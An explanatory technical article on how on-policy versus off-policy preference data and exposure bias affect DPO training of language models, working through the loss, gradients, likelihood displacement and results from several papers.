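# On-policy data and exposure bias in preference optimisation: do models learn preferences better from their own responses?

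## What are exposure bias and on-policy data?

Preference optimisation is a late stage in training a language model. The model learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt, with the better one marked, rather than by copying single good answers. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed how to do this without reinforcement learning, and its method, DPO, became a standard tool for open models. The data are on-policy when the model being trained writes the responses, and off-policy when other models or people write them.

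Researchers disagree about how much this difference matters, and why. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Workflow*, note widespread reports that training on fresh responses from the model works much better than training on a dataset collected beforehand. A common explanation is exposure bias, the mismatch between the text a model trains on and the text of its own that it later has to continue. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, doubt that this mismatch is so important, and argue that results depend mostly on the quality of the preferred response.

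*Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a preference pair. The prompt asks for an explanation of how solar panels work. The preferred response, usually called the chosen one, opens "PV cells absorb sunlight during the day". The rejected response opens "PV cells discharge mystical energy absorbed from moonbeams during the night". The chosen response is clearly better, but it is much less clear what a model gains from the comparison if it would have written neither response and opened with "Solar panels contain silicon" instead.

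### How DPO scores a pair

The model being trained is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. A policy is a probability distribution over responses, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model with weights $\theta$ writes response $y$ to prompt $x$. The reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is a frozen copy of the model from before preference training. It is usually the checkpoint from supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the earlier stage in which the model imitates given answers. The chosen response is $y_w$ (the winner) and the rejected response is $y_l$ (the loser).

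DPO rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that every response has a hidden score, or reward, $r^*(x,y)$, and that the probability of a judge preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$p^*(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two responses with equal scores each win half the time. A response that leads by one point wins 73% of comparisons, and one that leads by three points wins 95%. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that human preference may be more complicated than this, but they use the formula, as most work in the area does.

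The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains a separate network, the reward model, to estimate $r^*$. It then searches for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

where the average runs over prompts and over the policy's own responses. The KL divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. The problem has an exact solution:

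$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\,r(x,y)\Big)$$

In words: take the reference model's probability for each response, scale it up where the reward is high, and divide by $Z(x)$ so that everything adds up to one. The trouble is that $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, which is far too expensive to compute. Rafailov and colleagues got round it by solving the equation for the reward instead:

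$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Since $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone, it cancels. Now put the policy $\pi_\theta$ in the place of $\pi^*$, and write $\rho(y)$ for the ratio $\pi_\theta(y \mid x) / \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. The DPO loss, averaged over a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of prompts with their pairs, is then:

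$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho(y_w) - \beta \log \rho(y_l)\big)\Big]$$

The quantity $\beta \log \rho(y)$ is the implicit reward. It is positive when the policy is more likely than the reference model to write the response, and negative when the policy is less likely to. Training widens the gap between the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses.

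At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, both implicit rewards are zero, and the formula gives the chosen response a 50% chance of winning. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a common value, doubling the probability of the chosen response and halving that of the rejected one raises the predicted chance only to 53%. To reach 90%, the ratio between the two probabilities has to grow by a factor of about 3.5 billion. Because a response's probability is the product of the probabilities of its words, that factor comes to only about 12% per word when spread over 200 words.

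The loss does not depend on who wrote $y_w$ and $y_l$. Much of the work discussed here takes its pairs from UltraFeedback, a public collection of prompts, each with four responses from a range of models. The version usually used for DPO has about 61,000 pairs. Xiao and colleagues call these human preferences, though the original ratings came from GPT-4. Later experimenters often discard those ratings and let a reward model rank the responses, since human labels are expensive and a network can label new responses as fast as a policy writes them. Pan and colleagues use a reward model with 27 billion parameters, while Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, relabelled UltraFeedback with PairRM, which has 0.4 billion. In such experiments, "preference" means one reward model's ranking. The standard test of the trained policy is AlpacaEval 2. Its length-controlled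 win rate is the share of prompts on which a judge model prefers the policy's response to a baseline's, corrected for the advantage of longer answers.

### Training on correct text, writing from one's own

Concern about exposure bias predates DPO. A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token depends on all the text before it, called the prefix. In ordinary training, the prefix always comes from real text, even where the model would have written something else. This is called teacher forcing. When the trained model generates text, the prefix consists of its own earlier output.

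Suppose the training text contains "Solar panels turn sunlight into electricity". The model practises predicting "sunlight" after "Solar panels turn", and "into" after "Solar panels turn sunlight". But when it generates its own text, it picks "moonlight" after "Solar panels turn". The prefix "Solar panels turn moonlight" may occur nowhere in the training text, so the model may have had no direct practice at continuing from it. The most fluent continuation is probably "into electricity", which completes a false sentence that the next sentence has to build on.

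In *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) coined the term "exposure bias" for the problem that results when a model sees only real data during training and never "its own predictions". They expected the errors to accumulate quickly along the sequence. The underlying problem had already been observed in imitation learning, in which a program learns a task by copying an expert's decisions. DAgger, one remedy from that field, lets the program act, collects the situations it reaches, and has an expert label the right action in each. *Retrieving from Your Own Mistakes* (2026) applies the same method to document search.

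The first well-known remedy for text came a few months before the term "exposure bias". *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues, 2015) introduced a training procedure that randomly gives the model either the true previous word or one of its own at each token, using the model's words more often as training goes on. On image captions, this raised BLEU-4, a measure of overlap with human captions, from 28.8 to 30.6. Feeding the model its own words from the start of training lowered the score to 11.2. A control that substituted random words scored 29.2, so part of the benefit may come from practice with damaged prefixes of any kind.

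Ranzato and colleagues pointed out a flaw in the scheme: the word to predict always comes from the reference sentence, even when the prefix no longer matches it. If the reference is "I took a long walk" and the model has so far produced "I took a walk", the training target for the next position is "walk" again. Their method, MIXER, starts from an ordinarily trained model and gradually switches to reinforcement learning, which scores the whole sequence the model wrote. In on-policy preference training, the labeller also judges the model's whole response, so there is no target word to mismatch the prefix. The score of 11.2 is therefore a poor guide to how on-policy DPO should perform.

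He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) measured the harm from exposure bias in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*. They gave a model trained on Wikipedia either a real prefix or one it had generated, and compared the 20-word continuations. If exposure bias were severe, real prefixes should have led to much better continuations, and the advantage should have grown with the length of the prefix. Real prefixes improved scores on automatic measures by around 1%. Human raters, scoring from 0 to 5, gave continuations of 60-word prefixes 3.61 for quality after real text and 3.59 after the model's own. The gap was about 3% for how well the continuation fitted its context, and neither gap grew clearly as prefixes lengthened from 20 to 60 words. Shuffling the words of a real prefix lowered BLEU by 6 to 10%, but the effect faded as the model kept writing, which He and colleagues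 call self-recovery. They conclude that the field may have overestimated the problem of exposure bias.

Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022) reached the opposite conclusion in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*. Let $\epsilon$ be a model's average error per token on correct prefixes and $T$ the length of the text. If errors never compound, the total error is $T\epsilon$. In the worst case, one error ruins every token after it. An error can occur at any of $T$ positions and affect up to $T$ tokens, which gives a total of $T^2\epsilon$. For a text of 500 tokens, the two bounds differ by a factor of 500, so theory alone does little to settle how much errors compound in practice. Arora and colleagues therefore measured where GPT-2, a small model from 2019, falls between the bounds. They gave it 20,000 prompts of 50 tokens and let it write up to a length of 512. Accumulated error grew nearly with the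 square of the length. When the model always picked the most likely next token, the total error was 61% higher than it would have been without compounding, and one completion about a naval blockade got stuck repeating the same sentence. The excess was 39% with plain random sampling and 25% with sampling from a flattened distribution.

Part of the disagreement is about length, since He and colleagues looked at short continuations of short prefixes, where errors have little chance to compound. The 2022 figures also measure error as disagreement with a second GPT-2, fine-tuned on Wikipedia. This model stands in for a perfect writer, but there is no particular reason to trust its predictions of how a text should continue once it has gone wrong. And if changing the sampling rule removes more than half of the excess error, much of the harm comes from how words are picked from the model's predictions.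 The safest reading is that exposure bias is real, mild over a few dozen words, and possibly serious over several hundred.

Current models produce long answers, especially when they reason step by step. In *Backtracking When It Strays*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a 4-billion-parameter model trained on reasoning written by larger models. They compared its next-token predictions on its own reasoning with those on its teacher's, and found that the two diverged as the texts grew longer. Some of this would happen even without errors, because two texts about the same problem diverge anyway. They also found the reverse problem in the teacher. When it has to give token-by-token guidance on the student's flawed reasoning, the text is unfamiliar to it, and it mostly penalises the student's tokens without suggesting better ones. A DPO labeller has an easier task, since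 it only ranks two finished responses, but it too can encounter text unlike any in its training data.

### The same mismatch inside DPO

DPO does not look like next-word prediction, but it contains it. The probability of a response is a product over its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum:

$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is the part of the response before it. Every prefix in the sum comes from the dataset. While DPO computes its loss, the policy generates no text and only assigns probabilities to each next token of an existing response. This is teacher forcing again, applied to both the chosen and the rejected response.

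For the pair about solar panels, the loss adjusts what the policy does after "PV cells". If the policy rarely begins with those words, the adjustment affects its actual answers only to the extent that it generalises to other openings. In an on-policy pair, the prefixes are ones the policy does reach. This is the exposure-bias argument for on-policy data. *GRAFT* (2026), a paper on planning with software tools, gives the standard version, which is that training on samples from the current policy exposes the model to the states it will encounter in use.

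Unlike the older setting, DPO deliberately includes bad text in its training data. A prefix like "PV cells discharge mystical energy" does occur in training, but DPO only trains the model to make the words that follow it less likely. The pair has no example of a response that starts badly and then corrects itself, so the model gets little direct practice at recovering from mistakes.

Xiao and colleagues also object to the sum itself, because it gives every token the same weight even though early tokens are more uncertain and everything later depends on them. They cut 1,000 UltraFeedback pairs short at various points, let models finish them, and scored the results. The difference in quality between chosen and rejected responses appeared very early and then levelled off. Their remedy is to cut the longer response in each pair to the length of the shorter one, so that the early tokens count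 for more. With a Mistral model trained on UltraFeedback, which is off-policy for it, this raised DPO's length-controlled win rate from 12.9% to 24.7%. With a Llama-3 model trained on on-policy pairs, the gain was smaller, from 65.9% to 70.4%, and the win rate without the length correction fell from 63.3% to 58.2% as answers became about a fifth shorter.

We would expect a larger gain on off-policy data if exposure bias were at work, but the gain is weak evidence for it because the two models started from very different levels. Equal lengths also stop DPO from learning that longer responses are better, and this could explain much of the improvement even if prefixes played no role.

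### What counts as on-policy

*Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2024), a survey of image generators, draws two separate distinctions. Data is on-policy if the current model wrote the responses and off-policy if an older or external model did. Training is online if feedback arrives during training and offline if all of it arrives beforehand. Papers on DPO often conflate the two distinctions. Sun and colleagues, for instance, use "off-policy" for training on any static dataset. But a static dataset can consist of the model's own responses, as in the offline procedure of *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026), which learns from a fixed log of samples from the reference model.

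In the strictest form of on-policy training, the policy generates new responses at every training step, so the prefixes it learns from are always nearly current. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes one such method, online AI feedback, by Guo and colleagues. The current model generates two responses, a second language model picks the better one, and the current model trains on the pair with the DPO loss.

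More often, the policy generates responses in rounds, a method called iterative DPO. In Dong and colleagues' version, each round trains the policy on all the pairs gathered so far, samples two responses to each prompt in a new batch, has them labelled, and adds them to the pool. The policy changes during a round but its training data do not, and the pool keeps responses from checkpoints several rounds old. "On-policy" here means generated by a recent checkpoint. Iterative DPO requires repeated generation and labelling, and *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) proposes an offline substitute for that reason.

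Sampling can also happen just once, before training. In their original outline of DPO, Rafailov and colleagues sample both responses from the reference model, collect preference labels, then train offline. Using a public dataset instead is a shortcut, but the reference model may differ from the model that wrote the responses. When that model is unavailable, they advise first fine-tuning the reference model on the chosen responses to reduce the mismatch.

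Data sampled once are on-policy only at the start. The more training changes the policy, the more off-policy they become, and the change can be large. Dong and colleagues cite a 2022 Anthropic run that used reinforcement learning instead of DPO. On average, the trained policy gave its responses more than $e^{25}$ (over 70 billion) times the probability that the starting model gave them. Dong and colleagues conclude that a dataset collected in advance is unlikely to be enough to find the best policy.

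Finally, a pair can have only one on-policy response. SPIN, as summarised in *Online Self-Preferring Language Models* (2024), takes the chosen response from the fine-tuning data and uses the policy to generate the rejected one. The model is therefore trained on its own prefixes, but only in responses it learns to move away from.

The experiment on exposure bias by Pan and colleagues belongs in this last group, but its wording is inconsistent. They report a common belief that "exposure bias arising from on-policy data" helps a model learn preferences, as though on-policy data caused the bias. They later call the effect of adding such data "exposure bias mitigation". Only the second phrase matches the usage that Ranzato and colleagues began. The belief they test is therefore that on-policy data reduces exposure bias and that this reduction helps. For the test, they generated on-policy responses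 only as rejected responses and mixed them into existing off-policy data. The chosen responses, which the policy is trained to favour, still had prefixes that the policy did not write.

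## What does DPO do with responses the model would not have written itself?

Since the DPO loss ignores who wrote a response, any disadvantage of off-policy pairs must come from what each training step does to the policy's probabilities. The gradient of the loss gives the direction of that step. With $\hat r(y) = \beta \log \rho(y)$ for the implicit reward, it is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\underbrace{\sigma\big(\hat r(y_l) - \hat r(y_w)\big)}_{\text{weight}}\Big(\underbrace{\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}_{\text{push up}} - \underbrace{\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}_{\text{push down}}\Big)\Big]$$

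Each training step moves against this gradient, which pushes the log-probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected response down with equal force, in proportion to the weight. The weight is the probability that the current implicit rewards assign to the wrong ranking. Once they give the chosen response a 90% probability of being preferred, the weight is 0.1 and the pair has little further effect.

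At the first step of DPO, both implicit rewards are zero, so every pair has the same weight in the gradient, $\sigma(0) = 1/2$, even if the model would never have written either response. The origin of a response matters because raising the probability of the chosen response and lowering that of the rejected one also changes the probabilities of the model's other possible responses.

### Where the probability goes

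A language model computes a score, called a logit, for every possible next word, then exponentiates the logits and divides each result by their sum to get probabilities. A gradient step of size one to reduce the log-probability of word $i$ lowers that word's logit by $1 - p_i$ and raises the logit of every other word $j$ by $p_j$, so the logits of words that were already likely rise the most.

Suppose there are only three possible words, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05.

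| | Common word | Middling word | Rare word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| After one step against the rare word | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| After one step against the common word | 0.58 | 0.36 | 0.06 |

The step against the rare word lowers its probability by about four percentage points. The common word gains almost eleven points, because the middling word also loses nearly seven, even though it wasn't rejected. The step against the common word lowers its probability by twelve points, and eleven of them go to the middling word. Real training steps are far smaller, but they shift probability in the same directions.

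An off-policy rejected response consists mostly of words the policy would seldom have picked. When DPO lowers their probability, it removes little that the model would have said and makes the model's usual choices more likely, good or bad. An on-policy rejected response contains those usual choices, so lowering their probability makes alternatives more likely. This reason for using on-policy rejected responses does not depend on exposure bias.

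DPO also pushes up the chosen response. At the first word where the two responses differ, both pushes act on the same logits and their side effects cancel, so the chosen word's logit rises by one, the rejected word's falls by one, and the rest don't change. With the middling word chosen and the rare word rejected, the three probabilities become about 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01. After that word, the responses have different prefixes, so the side effects no longer cancel. In the pair about solar panels, the responses first differ at "absorb" and "discharge". DPO then pushes down "mystical" after "PV cells discharge", where there is no chosen word to gain the probability that "mystical" loses.

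The words of a real network also share parameters, so a push at one place has effects elsewhere. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on models that refuse harmless requests, restates a formula for this from Ren and Sutherland (2024). If a model takes one step on prompt $x$ with learning rate $\eta$, its log-probabilities for another prompt $x'$ change by approximately

$$\Delta \log \pi(y \mid x') \approx -\eta\; \mathcal{A}(x')\; \mathcal{K}(x', x)\; \mathcal{G}(x, y)$$

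$\mathcal{G}$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits at the training example, $\mathcal{K}$ measures how strongly training on one prompt affects the network's logits for the other, and $\mathcal{A}$ converts changes in logits into changes in log-probabilities. The three-word example is the simplest case, with one prompt and logits that move independently. When $\mathcal{K}$ is large, lowering the probability of the rejected response also lowers the probability of similar text, which often includes the chosen response.

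Ren and Sutherland call the result the squeezing effect, in which the chosen response becomes less likely during training meant to make it more likely. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes the effect to the updates that lower the probability of rejected responses, and recommends an optimiser that damps movement in the directions where the loss curves most sharply. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) narrows the cause to "easy negatives", rejected responses for which the loss is already small but these updates remain large and noisy. This explanation cannot apply at the start of training, when every pair has the same loss of $\log 2$ (about 0.69), but it may well apply to off-policy pairs later, if the policy quickly learns to distinguish the chosen response from the rejected one.

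The push down may also have benefits. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separated the two pushes and found that the push up accounted for most of the effect on data similar to the training set, where the push down had no clear effect. Later in training, the push down did change the model's behaviour on unfamiliar data, and it may help DPO generalise better than supervised fine-tuning. Its effect on win rates was ambiguous.

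### Chosen responses that become less likely

DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the two implicit rewards, so it can fall even when the chosen response loses probability, provided the rejected one loses more. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named this likelihood displacement and looked for it in a minimal setting with one prompt and two single-token responses. The prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed. They first fine-tuned each model on the preferred answers and then ran DPO.

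In every configuration, the probability of the chosen token fell at some point during training, by 0.21 to 0.96. When OLMo-1B, a small open model, was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" dropped from 0.99 to 0.03, but the tokens that gained most were harmless variants such as lower-case "yes".

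With freely moving logits, none of this could happen, since the chosen word always gains at the point where the responses differ. The explanation lies in how the last layer of the network works. It represents the context as a vector $h$ and each token $v$ as a vector $W_v$, and the logit of $v$ is their inner product. A DPO step moves $h$ in the direction $W_{y_w} - W_{y_l}$, so the logit of every token changes in proportion to

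$$\langle W_v,\; W_{y_w} - W_{y_l} \rangle$$

"No" and "Never" have similar meanings, so subtracting one word's vector from the other's removes much of what they share. The remainder can point towards almost anything, including "Yes".

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score from the vectors $h$ that the model computes for each token. Let $H_w$ be the sum of those vectors over the chosen response and $H_l$ the sum over the rejected one. The score is $\langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \lVert H_w \rVert^2$, and pairs with high scores cause the most displacement. In one experiment, training meant to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse unsafe requests instead lowered its refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs with high scores prevented the drop.

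Their analysis covers both on-policy and off-policy pairs, and it does not show that on-policy data is always better. Two samples from one model for the same prompt may well be more alike than responses from two different models. With on-policy sampling, DPO lowers the probability of responses the model would actually write, which can change its behaviour, but the sampling can also produce the near-identical pairs for which displacement is worst.

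### Mixing origins within a pair

A pair has two members, so there are four combinations of on-policy and off-policy. Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *3D-Properties*, tested all four. The title refers to three properties of DPO: a drastic drop in the probability of rejected responses, degradation into merely suppressing them, and dispersion of the freed probability to responses outside the data. Their theory starts from the derivatives of the loss $\ell$ with respect to the probabilities of the chosen response, $\pi^+$, and the rejected one, $\pi^-$:

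$$\frac{\partial \ell / \partial \pi^-}{\partial \ell / \partial \pi^+} = -\frac{\pi^+}{\pi^-}$$

As $\pi^-$ approaches zero, the ratio grows without limit. Yan and colleagues infer that the push against the rejected response eventually outweighs the push toward the chosen one. An on-policy rejected response starts with a higher probability, so it takes longer to reach this stage, which would explain why on-policy data work better.

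The derivation is correct, but it supports less than it seems to, and the experiments are better evidence. Training adjusts the network's parameters, which act on log-probabilities, and switching from a probability to its logarithm multiplies each derivative by that probability. The ratio of the two derivatives then becomes exactly $-1$, so the two responses are pushed with equal force, as in the gradient above. The appendix of *3D-Properties* gets a similar result for single tokens, where the gradients from the two responses are on the same scale.

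The first experiment used a toy model, a small network that picks one of ten responses to each of four prompts. Four responses served as chosen, four as rejected, and two never appeared in the data. An on-policy response started at a probability of 0.12 and an off-policy one at 0.02. When all eight responses in the data were on-policy, the best response's probability rose to about 0.6 and little probability moved to the unseen responses, though the chosen responses eventually became less likely in long runs. The other combinations did worse. However, because probabilities must add up to one, the two unseen responses share 0.04 if all eight responses in the data start at 0.12, and 0.84 if all eight start at 0.02. The off-policy model therefore starts with most of its probability on responses absent from the data, a severe and perhaps atypical handicap.

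The second experiment used problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems, and Baichuan2, a Chinese and English model with versions of 13 and 33 billion parameters. For on-policy data, the 33B model wrote eight solutions to each problem, and GPT-4, given the official solution, picked the best and the worst. Filtering left 5,826 pairs. For off-policy data, the chosen responses were the official solutions, and a weaker model, Qwen-7B, wrote the rejected ones. GPT-4 then marked the trained models' answers to 2,000 held-out MATH problems and to 1,072 problems from SuperCLUE-Math, which was not used in training. In the table below, the first figure in each cell is the percentage of answers with a correct final result, and the second is the percentage with full marks.

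| Chosen / rejected | 13B, MATH | 13B, SuperCLUE | 33B, MATH | 33B, SuperCLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 12.2 / 6.0 | 58.8 / 46.3 | 36.5 / 25.7 | 84.4 / 79.5 |
| On-policy / on-policy | 14.4 / 7.9 | 64.6 / 52.8 | 37.5 / 29.9 | 86.6 / 80.2 |
| Off-policy / on-policy | 9.2 / 4.8 | 61.8 / 47.9 | 36.6 / 29.2 | 79.0 / 72.2 |
| On-policy / off-policy | 12.8 / 4.3 | 57.0 / 41.2 | 37.3 / 28.2 | 84.9 / 74.8 |
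| Off-policy / off-policy | 9.3 / 3.2 | 52.9 / 39.5 | 38.1 / 28.6 | 85.8 / 80.2 |

Fully on-policy pairs improved on the starting model in every column and were best, or tied for best, in all but one comparison. Yan and colleagues warn that pairing an official solution with the model's own wrong answer, a common practice in industry, is harmful, but their detailed figures are more mixed. These mixed pairs lowered the 13B model's scores on MATH and raised them on SuperCLUE. They improved the 33B model on MATH, at least on full marks, but lowered its SuperCLUE scores by five to seven points. Fully off-policy pairs made the 13B model worse in every column but the 33B model slightly better. With tests of this size, differences of a point or so could be chance.

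The data in the 13B columns are also not strictly on-policy. The 13B model was too weak to produce enough good solutions, so it trained on those of the 33B model. Yan and colleagues treat these as on-policy because the two models had the same training data. But the 33B model gives the tokens of these chosen solutions a typical probability of about 70%, and the 13B model only about 40%. For the official solutions, the figures are 24% and 19%. The 13B model therefore trained on another model's text that was fairly familiar to it, and this text gave it the largest gains in the experiment. That suggests that familiarity, good quality, or both can produce such gains without strict on-policy sampling.

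The measured probabilities don't fit the theory very well either. The chosen responses became less likely only in the fully on-policy run. In the other three combinations they became more likely, for both model sizes, yet the models mostly did worse. The probability of the rejected responses fell most slowly in the fully on-policy run, as the theory predicts. But for the 33B model, it fell by almost the same amount in the two combinations with official solutions as chosen responses (0.073 and 0.078 in log-probability per token), and these ended eight points apart in full marks on SuperCLUE.

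The paper's remedy is to give the rejected response a smaller $\beta$ than the chosen one. This added a point or less to the 33B model's on-policy results, and making the rejected response's $\beta$ very small hurt performance on a poetry task.

### Can DPO learn a response that the reference model would never give?

Work on models that describe images has produced a stronger claim, that DPO cannot learn from such responses at all. These models hallucinate things that are not in the picture, and a common remedy is to have people or a stronger model correct the descriptions, then use the corrections as the chosen responses. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, argue that DPO often cannot learn these corrections because they are off-policy. They call a response on-policy if its probability under the reference model exceeds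 some small threshold, whoever wrote it. If a response's probability approaches zero under the reference model but not under the policy, the KL penalty that DPO inherits from RLHF goes to infinity, so they conclude that DPO can "never" learn a strictly off-policy response.

A softmax model gives every text a probability above zero, so a large enough reward could make any response likely, but the reward needed can be impractically large. Suppose an official MATH solution has 200 tokens, each with a probability of 24%, the typical value under the 33B Baichuan model. The whole solution then has a probability of about $10^{-124}$. One of the model's own solutions of the same length has a probability of about $10^{-31}$. Both are close to zero, so the ratio between them is more informative than a fixed threshold. By the formula for the ideal policy, with $\beta$ at 0.1, the official solution would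 need a reward lead of about 21 points to become as likely as the model's own. A lead of three points is already enough to win 95% of comparisons. The argument therefore holds in practice for a particular long text, and coverage theorems develop the same idea. The model may still learn something from the text, because what it learns about accuracy from one wording may carry over to another.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) claim in *P²-DPO* that as the reference probability of the chosen response goes to zero, its implicit reward $\beta \log(\pi_\theta / \pi_{\text{ref}})$ goes to infinity, the weight on the pair's gradient goes to zero, and the update vanishes. This holds only if $\pi_\theta$ stays fixed while $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ shrinks. At the start of training the two are equal, so their ratio is one however small they both are, and the weight is one half. The implicit reward becomes large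 only after training has raised the response's probability by a large factor, so it cannot explain why training would fail to start.

Yang and colleagues make the argument more carefully. They accept that the first weight is one half, but argue that after one update the implicit reward becomes so large that the weight collapses, long before the model is likely to produce the response. One update is surely too few. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the weight falls to 0.1 only when the ratio between the probabilities of the two responses has grown by a factor of 3.5 billion, and their learning rate was one in a million. But they are right that the weight can become small while the model is still very unlikely to write the chosen response. Even if the whole factor goes to the 200-token solution, the typical probability of its tokens rises only from 24% to 27%. In the Baichuan experiment, the typical token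 probability of official solutions paired with on-policy rejected ones rose from 24% to 28%.

This work's method, OPA-DPO, changes the model before DPO rather than the data. The model first describes a set of images, and GPT-4V corrects the hallucinations with as few changes as possible. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model on the corrected descriptions and on reference descriptions, and DPO starts from the fine-tuned model. This new reference model assigns the corrections a higher probability than the original model did. On AMBER, a test of image description, the open model LLaVA-1.5 produced responses with hallucinations at the following rates.

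| | 7B model | 13B model |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 34.7% | 31.8% |
| Supervised step only | 23.2% | 21.4% |
| DPO only | 22.6% | 27.5% |
| Supervised step, then DPO | 11.6% | 12.8% |

Combining the steps clearly works best, though the model then mentions fewer of the objects in a picture. But DPO alone, on corrections the model had never learned to write, removed a third of the 7B model's hallucinations. That is hard to reconcile with the statement that such learning is "nearly impossible", although Yang and colleagues use an extended loss that also compares intact with damaged images, which may account for some of the gain. For the 7B model, the gains from the two steps also add up almost exactly, with 11.5 points from one, 12.1 from the other and 23.1 from both together. If the supervised step had enabled DPO to learn from the corrections, the combined gain should exceed the sum,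 as it does for the 13B model (10.4, 4.3 and 19.0).

They also measured how far each stage moved the 7B model on 200 heavily corrected descriptions. Ordinary DPO moved it by an average KL divergence of 0.039 per token, which they take as a sign that DPO cannot reach off-policy responses. Yet DPO after the supervised step moved it even less, by 0.025. The supervised step moved it by 0.276, with a learning rate twenty times that of DPO. DPO seems to have changed the model little whether or not the responses were familiar.

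In P²-DPO, the model writes both responses itself under different conditions. For one kind of pair, it writes the chosen response with an enlarged view of the important part of the image and the rejected one with that part erased. For the other kind, it writes the rejected response from a noisy image. With LLaVA-1.5-7B, P²-DPO lowered the hallucination rate on AMBER from 36.4% to 26.7%, while DPO on off-policy pairs with human corrections lowered it only to 34.5%. With the newer Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the rate was 29.0% before training, 24.9% after P²-DPO and 29.3% after DPO on the human-corrected pairs, though those pairs improved several other scores.

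These comparisons change more than the origin of the data, since P²-DPO also adds a loss term and weights the pairs. In an ablation, removing the additional loss raised the rate from 29.3% to 33.1%, not far below the rate for the human pairs. Zhang and colleagues also report that the human pairs lie much further from the model's own preferences, averaging −58.5 on their index, against +12.4 and +45.6 for the two kinds of self-made pairs. This gap does not show that the gradient vanishes for the human pairs.

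### Giving familiar pairs more weight

If the trouble with DPO is that it weights all pairs equally at the start, one could change the weights. Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) do this in *WPO* (weighted preference optimisation), using an existing off-policy dataset. They imagine sampling pairs of responses from the current policy indefinitely and keeping only those already in the dataset, which have labels. Each pair would then appear with a frequency proportional to $\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$. WPO avoids this sampling by multiplying each pair's DPO loss by two weights, one for each response.

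Raw probabilities would be useless here, because for long responses they differ by many orders of magnitude and a handful of pairs would decide everything. WPO uses a geometric average per token, and divides by the probability the policy would expect for a word it sampled itself. If the response has $n$ tokens and $\pi_t(v)$ is the policy's probability for token $v$ at position $t$, the weight is

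$$w = \Bigg(\prod_{t=1}^{n} \frac{\pi_t(y_t)}{\sum_{v} \pi_t(v)^2}\Bigg)^{1/n}$$

The division corrects for prompts on which the model is generally unsure, so that its own responses all get similar weights. Without it, the MATH pairs of the 33B Baichuan model would have weights of about 0.48 when fully on-policy, 0.17 with an official solution as the chosen response, and 0.09 when fully off-policy. Reweighting makes unfamiliar pairs count less, but it only loosely imitates on-policy training because it cannot add responses that the dataset lacks.

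On UltraFeedback, WPO raised the length-controlled win rate of a Mistral 7B model from 20.6% with DPO to 24.4%, and that of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 28.2% to 33.8%. These are averages over five runs, with standard deviations of 0.5 to 1.4 points. Without the correction for prompts on which the model is unsure, Mistral reached only 22.0%. When the data already included the model's own responses alongside those of GPT-4-turbo, WPO raised Mistral from 37.9% to 42.0% and Llama-3 from 44.2% to 45.8%, so the gain shrank only for Llama-3. On grade-school arithmetic, Llama-3 scored lower after WPO (72.0%) than after off-policy DPO (74.7%).

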